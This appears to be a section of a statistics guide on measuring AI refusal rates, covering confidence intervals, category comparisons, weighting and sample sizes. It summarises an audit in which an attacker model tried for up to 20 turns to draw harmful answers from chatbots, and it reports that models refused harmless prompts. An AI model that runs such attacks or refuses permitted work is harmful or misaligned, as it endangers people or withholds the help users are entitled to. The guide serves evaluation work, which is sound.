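| Biology | 8 | 75% (6 of 8) | 41% to 93% | 60% | 37% to 79% |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | 17% (1 of 6) | 3% to 56% | 40% | 18% to 66% |
| Politics | 4 | 75% (3 of 4) | 30% to 95% | 45% | 19% to 75% |
| Routine requests | 2 | 0% (0 of 2) | 0% to 66% | 0% | 0% to 66% |
| All | 20 | 50% (10 of 20) | 30% to 70% | 45% | 31% to 60% |

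All the intervals use the Wilson formula. For the modal rates, the sample size is the number of prompts. For the session rates, it is the number of sessions divided by 2.4, the design effect for the whole audit. (The routine requests had no refusals at all, so their session interval also uses the two prompts.)

Dividing an audit into four equal categories roughly doubles the width of each category's interval, because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size. All four modal intervals in the table include 50%, the rate for the whole audit.

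### Testing the difference between two categories

Refusal was the most common outcome for three of the four politics prompts (75%) and one of the six cybersecurity prompts (17%), but with so few prompts, this gap of 58 percentage points could easily be due to chance. *Fisher's exact test* calculates how often chance alone would produce a result at least this unusual. Four refusals can be distributed among ten prompts in 210 ways. Politics gets exactly three refusals in 24 of them, all four in one, and none in 15. These are all the outcomes that are no more likely than the observed one, and they add up to 40 of the 210 ways, so the two-sided *p*-value is 0.19. With twice as many prompts in each category and the same percentages, it would be 0.02.

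The session rates for the two categories are almost the same, at 45% and 40%. Three politics prompts were refused in three of five sessions, and three cybersecurity prompts in two of five. Using the most common outcome classifies those politics prompts as refused and those cybersecurity prompts as not refused, although they differ by only one session per prompt. Session rates are therefore better for comparing categories, although the five-point difference here has a standard error of about 20 points.

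A category with few prompts can be enough to show a difference in refusal rates if the difference is very large. Weidener and colleagues found that Anthropic's models refused 35% of sessions on scripting tasks about dangerous pathogens, compared with 100% for the seven other types of task at the same risk level. They report a *p*-value of about 5 × 10⁻⁷⁵, but that treats every session as independent. The published rates for Claude Opus 4.6 imply that it refused about one of the five scripting prompts and all 42 others. Fisher's test on those prompts gives a *p*-value of 0.00003, which is still strong evidence.

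Refusal rates in two categories can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so a comparison should test the difference directly. If a model refuses 40 of 100 prompts in one category and 56 of 100 in another, the Wilson intervals are 31% to 50% and 46% to 65%. They overlap, but Fisher's test gives a *p*-value of about 0.03.

The same applies to changes within a category. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested ways to make model judges more accurate on 1,753 examples in five categories. Adding one sentence of category-specific instructions raised accuracy by 3.0 points overall. Mathematics gained 12.0 points, but the changes in two other categories fell within intervals of about four points either way, so Lail and Markham don't count them as gains. In the smallest category, with 159 examples, accuracy fell from 34.0%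 to 32.1%, which they treat as noise. Their caution is sensible, but the judge scored the same examples with and without the extra sentence, so a paired test within each category would have detected smaller changes than comparing them with the category's interval does.

### Combining categories into a total

The 50% modal refusal rate for the invented audit gives every prompt the same weight. An auditor could instead give every category the same weight:

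(75 + 16.7 + 75 + 0) / 4 = 41.7%

The same choice changes the session refusal rate from 45% to 36%. The pooled rate depends on how many prompts the auditor happened to write about each subject. Weighting the categories equally avoids this but gives each routine request four times the weight of each biology prompt. If refusal had been the most common outcome for one of the two routine requests, the equally weighted rate would have risen by 12.5 points and the pooled rate by 5 points.

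The mix of categories can also change how models compare. RefusalBench has equal numbers of prompts at three risk levels. Weidener and colleagues report overall refusal rates of 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 46.3% for Grok 4.20, or about two to one. Claude refused 76.6%, 96.2% and 100% of prompts at the lowest, middle and highest levels, while Grok refused 3.0%, 54.0% and 81.7%. If a laboratory sent nine prompts at the lowest level for every one at the middle level, then at these rates Claude would refuse 79% of its requests and Grok 8%, or almost ten to one.

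An auditor who knows what people ask can weight the categories to match. If 95% of requests to the model in the invented audit were routine, 3% were about cybersecurity, and 1% each were about biology and politics, the weighted session refusal rate would be 2.3%. But nearly all the weight would fall on routine requests, a category with only two prompts. The interval for that category goes up to 66%, so the rate in real use could be as high as 65%. An audit made up mostly of risky prompts can't give a good estimate for ordinary use, however the categories are weighted.

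### When there are many categories

Each 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate. With 12 independent intervals, the chance that at least one misses is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Comparing all the categories with each other makes the problem worse, because 12 categories form 66 pairs.

Picking out the category with the highest rate adds another error. Suppose a model's true refusal rate is 30% in each of 12 categories, and the auditor runs ten prompts in each. On average, the highest of the 12 observed rates will be 54%. If the auditor retests that category with new prompts, the expected rate is 30%, so the model may appear to have changed. With 100 prompts per category, the highest rate would average about 37%.

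Both problems arise with Larsen's 12 keyword categories. The table gives the share of unstable prompts in four of these categories. A prompt is unstable if its most common label covered fewer than 80% of sessions.

| Category | Prompts | Unstable | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 112 | 89.3% | 82% to 94% |
| Hacking | 118 | 22% | 15% to 30% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 20% | 10% to 37% |
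| Self-harm | 15 | 0% | 0% to 20% |

The difference between copyright and the other categories is too large for the number of categories or the small samples to explain. The evidence that self-harm is the most stable category is much weaker. Fisher's test comparing self-harm with misinformation gives a *p*-value of 0.16, even before correcting for choosing self-harm because it had the lowest rate. Larsen suggests that safety training gives models clear guidance on self-harm. That may be true, but 15 prompts are too few to establish that self-harm is more stable than the other categories. Larsen describes the wider analysis of what makes prompts unstable as exploratory because it involved many comparisons.

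Sorting by keyword can also put one prompt in two categories. The percentages in the table imply about 132 unstable prompts in the first three categories alone, but Larsen's highest overall figure for this model is 14.3% of 876 prompts, or about 125. Some prompts may therefore have matched more than one set of keywords.

### 420 attacks on seven chatbot systems

Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI on six kinds of harm named in a Canadian online safety bill. They tested the first three through both the developer interface and the consumer website, and Meta AI through its website only, making seven systems. In each attack, another language model had up to 20 turns to get a particular harmful answer. Of the 420 attacks, 145 (35%) succeeded. A failed attack isn't always a refusal, since the chatbot may have given a vague answer,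 but the statistical problems are the same.

The researchers chose ten target answers and attacked each one three times in English and three times in French, so each system faced 60 attacks. The list of targets gives these category sizes:

| Category | Targets | Attacks per system | Attacks on all seven systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate images without consent | 1 | 6 | 42 |
| Cyberbullying of children | 1 | 6 | 42 |
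| Inciting violence | 1 | 6 | 42 |
| Child self-harm | 2 | 12 | 84 |
| Fomenting hatred | 2 | 12 | 84 |
| Terrorism and extremism | 3 | 18 | 126 |
| All | 10 | 60 | 420 |

If all six attacks in a category such as cyberbullying succeed, the Wilson interval for the success rate is 61% to 100%. That interval applies only to the one target answer the six attacks were designed to elicit, so the sample size for a conclusion about cyberbullying in general is closer to one.

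Because the categories are small, Steel and colleagues report category results as counts instead of percentages and base their main claims on very large differences. For example, only one of 60 attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 through the developer interface, compared with about 37 of 60 against Gemini.

Some of their other claims need more data. They write that the ChatGPT website adds little or no protection against cyberbullying, because four of six attacks succeeded there and six of six succeeded through the developer interface. But four successes in six attempts give an interval of 30% to 90% for the success rate, so the website could be blocking anywhere from 10% to 70% of these attacks.

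They also report that attacks on Gemini's developer interface succeeded 77% of the time in English and 47% in French, and they consider this gap too large to be noise. Fisher's test on the 30 attacks in each language gives a *p*-value of 0.03. However, this was the largest language gap among the seven systems. If language made no difference for any system, seven independent tests would have about a 21% chance of producing at least one *p*-value this small. On the Gemini website, which served the same model in 60% of cases, the rates were 70% in English and 63% in French.

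The comparison of two Gemini versions gives the best argument for reporting results by category. The overall attack success rate barely changed, from 58% in the older version to 62% in the newer one, but successful self-harm attacks fell from ten of 12 to four of 12, and successful cyberbullying attacks rose from one of six to six of six. Fisher's test gives *p*-values of 0.04 and 0.02 for these two changes. Neither would pass a threshold adjusted for six categories (0.05/6, or 0.008), and the test treats repeated attacks on the same target as independent, so the changes are only suggestive. A repeat with more targets in those two categories could settle the question cheaply, since the whole audit cost only about $42 in outside services.

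### Remedies and their costs

The cheapest remedy is to choose the categories and the main comparisons before testing. Weidener and colleagues ranked their eight types of task in advance by how directly someone could act on the output, and predicted that refusals would rise with the rank. One planned test of this prediction took the place of 28 comparisons between pairs. On the harmless prompts, 24 of the 28 pairs of categories came out in the predicted order for Anthropic's models. Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, is therefore 0.71. (The researchers also report a Spearman correlation of 0.976, but their published rates give 0.88.)

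The top category in that ranking, stability optimisation, has only three harmless prompts. Weidener and colleagues consider this too few for firm conclusions and mark the category's results as exploratory. The models refused all three prompts every time. The published interval of 94% to 100% is based on 60 sessions, from four models with five sessions each per prompt. Treating each prompt as a single observation gives an interval of 44% to 100%. Without this category the correlation falls to 0.62, so part of the main result depends on these three prompts.

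Averaging over models can hide as much variation as averaging over categories. Structure prediction had the lowest refusal rate in the ranking, at 10.1% (ten refusals in 99 sessions). Claude Opus 4.7 began refusing two of the five prompts in this category, which would account for most or all of the ten.

A drawback of choosing categories in advance is that the auditor may later find a pattern they didn't plan for. The auditor can still report it as exploratory and test it again on new prompts.

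*Adjusted intervals* account for the number of categories. The Bonferroni method divides the 5% risk of error equally among them, which keeps the chance that any interval misses its true rate at or below 5%, even if the categories aren't independent. With four categories, each needs a 98.75% interval, which widens the biology interval from 41–93% to 33–95%. With 12 categories, the intervals become about 46% wider in large samples, and the auditor needs 2.1 times as many prompts to return them to their original width.

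An auditor can keep intervals narrower by adjusting only for the most important comparisons. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, measured how often misleading text leads models to a wrong answer. They named two primary comparisons, gave each a 97.5% interval, and treated everything else as descriptive.

*Hierarchical shrinkage* does for categories what the hierarchical model did for single prompts, pulling each rate towards the overall rate. In its simplest form,

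adjusted rate = overall rate + *w* × (category rate − overall rate)

where *w* = *V*/(*V* + *S*²). *V* is the variance of the true rates between categories, and *S* is the standard error of the category's own rate. For the session rates in the invented audit, *V* is about 0.020, meaning that true rates typically differ from the average by about 14 points. Biology has a *w* of 0.60, so its rate moves from 60% to 54%. Cybersecurity moves from 40% to 42%, and politics stays at 45%.

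Shrinkage corrects much of the overestimate for the highest category, but it biases the estimate for any category that really is different. Routine requests have a *w* of only 0.27, so their estimated refusal rate rises from zero to 33%, even though the auditor included them because they are harmless. It would be better to leave such a control group out of the calculation. An estimate of *V* from four categories is also very uncertain. A one-way analysis of variance, a single test of whether the four session rates differ at all, gives a *p*-value of about 0.17.

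A *minimum cell size* keeps an auditor from publishing percentages based on a handful of prompts. But small categories then disappear or have to be merged with others, even though the auditor may care about them most. The auditor can avoid this by publishing only counts for small categories. Any minimum is somewhat arbitrary, and even with Arawjo's minimum of 15, a rate near 50% has an interval of about 23 points either way.

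The minimum sample size for each category should be a number of independent prompts. In the test by Wang and colleagues, one group has 200 questions about minimum wages at different dates in only 43 places. Another has 192 unrelated questions. The groups are similar in size, but the second may support much more precise estimates.

### How many prompts to plan for

To estimate a refusal rate *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

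*n* = 3.84 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

independent prompts. The number is largest when *p* is 50%, so that is the safe assumption for planning.

| Goal | Independent prompts |
|---|---|
| One rate near 50%, to within 10 points | about 96 |
| One rate near 50%, to within 5 points | about 385 |
| Four categories, each to within 10 points | about 385 in total |
| Twelve categories, each to within 10 points | about 1,150 in total |
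| The same twelve, with Bonferroni intervals | about 2,460 in total |

Halving the margin requires four times as many prompts. These figures assume one session per prompt. If sessions vary as much as in the invented audit, running each prompt five times cuts the number of prompts needed for a ten-point margin from about 97 to 47, but raises the number of sessions to 235. For a model as consistent as GPT-5.5 in Kanke's audit, the auditor would still need about 90 prompts, even with five sessions each.

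The smaller the difference between two categories' refusal rates, the more prompts an auditor needs to detect it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 40% and 60%, an auditor needs about 95 prompts in each category. For rates of 45% and 55%, the auditor needs about 390 per category. For 40% and 45%, the session rates for cybersecurity and politics in the invented audit, the number is about 1,500.

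### A model report

A report should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the audit. Weidener and colleagues published the exact wording of their standing instruction, which can affect the refusal rate. In a follow-up on 36 prompts, they tested four alternative versions. The refusal rate varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Anthropic models, but by 27 to 87 points for three models from other companies, mainly because one version told the model to refuse when in doubt.

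The exact model matters too. The ChatGPT website gave Steel and colleagues a smaller model 93% of the time and the flagship model the other 7%. They also disclose that only about 58% of their attempted attacks were valid. Most of the others were invalid because the attacking model used the wrong language or revealed that it was running a test. Readers need such figures to judge whether the missing results could have changed the outcome.

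This is how a report on the invented audit might look, with invented dates and settings.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model M, version of 12 August 2026, through the developer interface |
| Dates | 1 to 5 September 2026, one session per prompt each day |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, no standing instruction, provider's filter on |
| Prompts | 20 unrelated prompts in four categories fixed before testing |
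| Sessions | 5 per prompt, 100 in total |
| Labels | Refusal (including filter blocks) or non-refusal (including partial help), assigned by one model judge |
| Rule for the modal label | The label of at least three of the five sessions |
| Missing calls | 0 of 100 |
| Session refusal rate | 45% (45 of 100), 95% interval 28.7% to 61.3%, clustered by prompt |
| Five-session modal refusal rate | 50% (10 of 20), 95% interval 29.9% to 70.1%, Wilson |
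| Split prompts | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Prompts with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 refusals | 5, 2, 3, 6, 1 and 3 |
| Weighting of totals | Every prompt counts equally |

The category table at the start of this section would go below it. In a summary, the auditor could put the main results in one sentence:

From 1 to 5 September 2026, Model M was given 20 prompts in five sessions each, at temperature 1.0. It refused in 45% of the 100 sessions (95% interval 29% to 61%, clustered by prompt). Refusal was the majority label for 10 of the 20 prompts (50%; 95% interval 30% to 70%). For 12 prompts, the outcome differed between sessions. No calls were missing.
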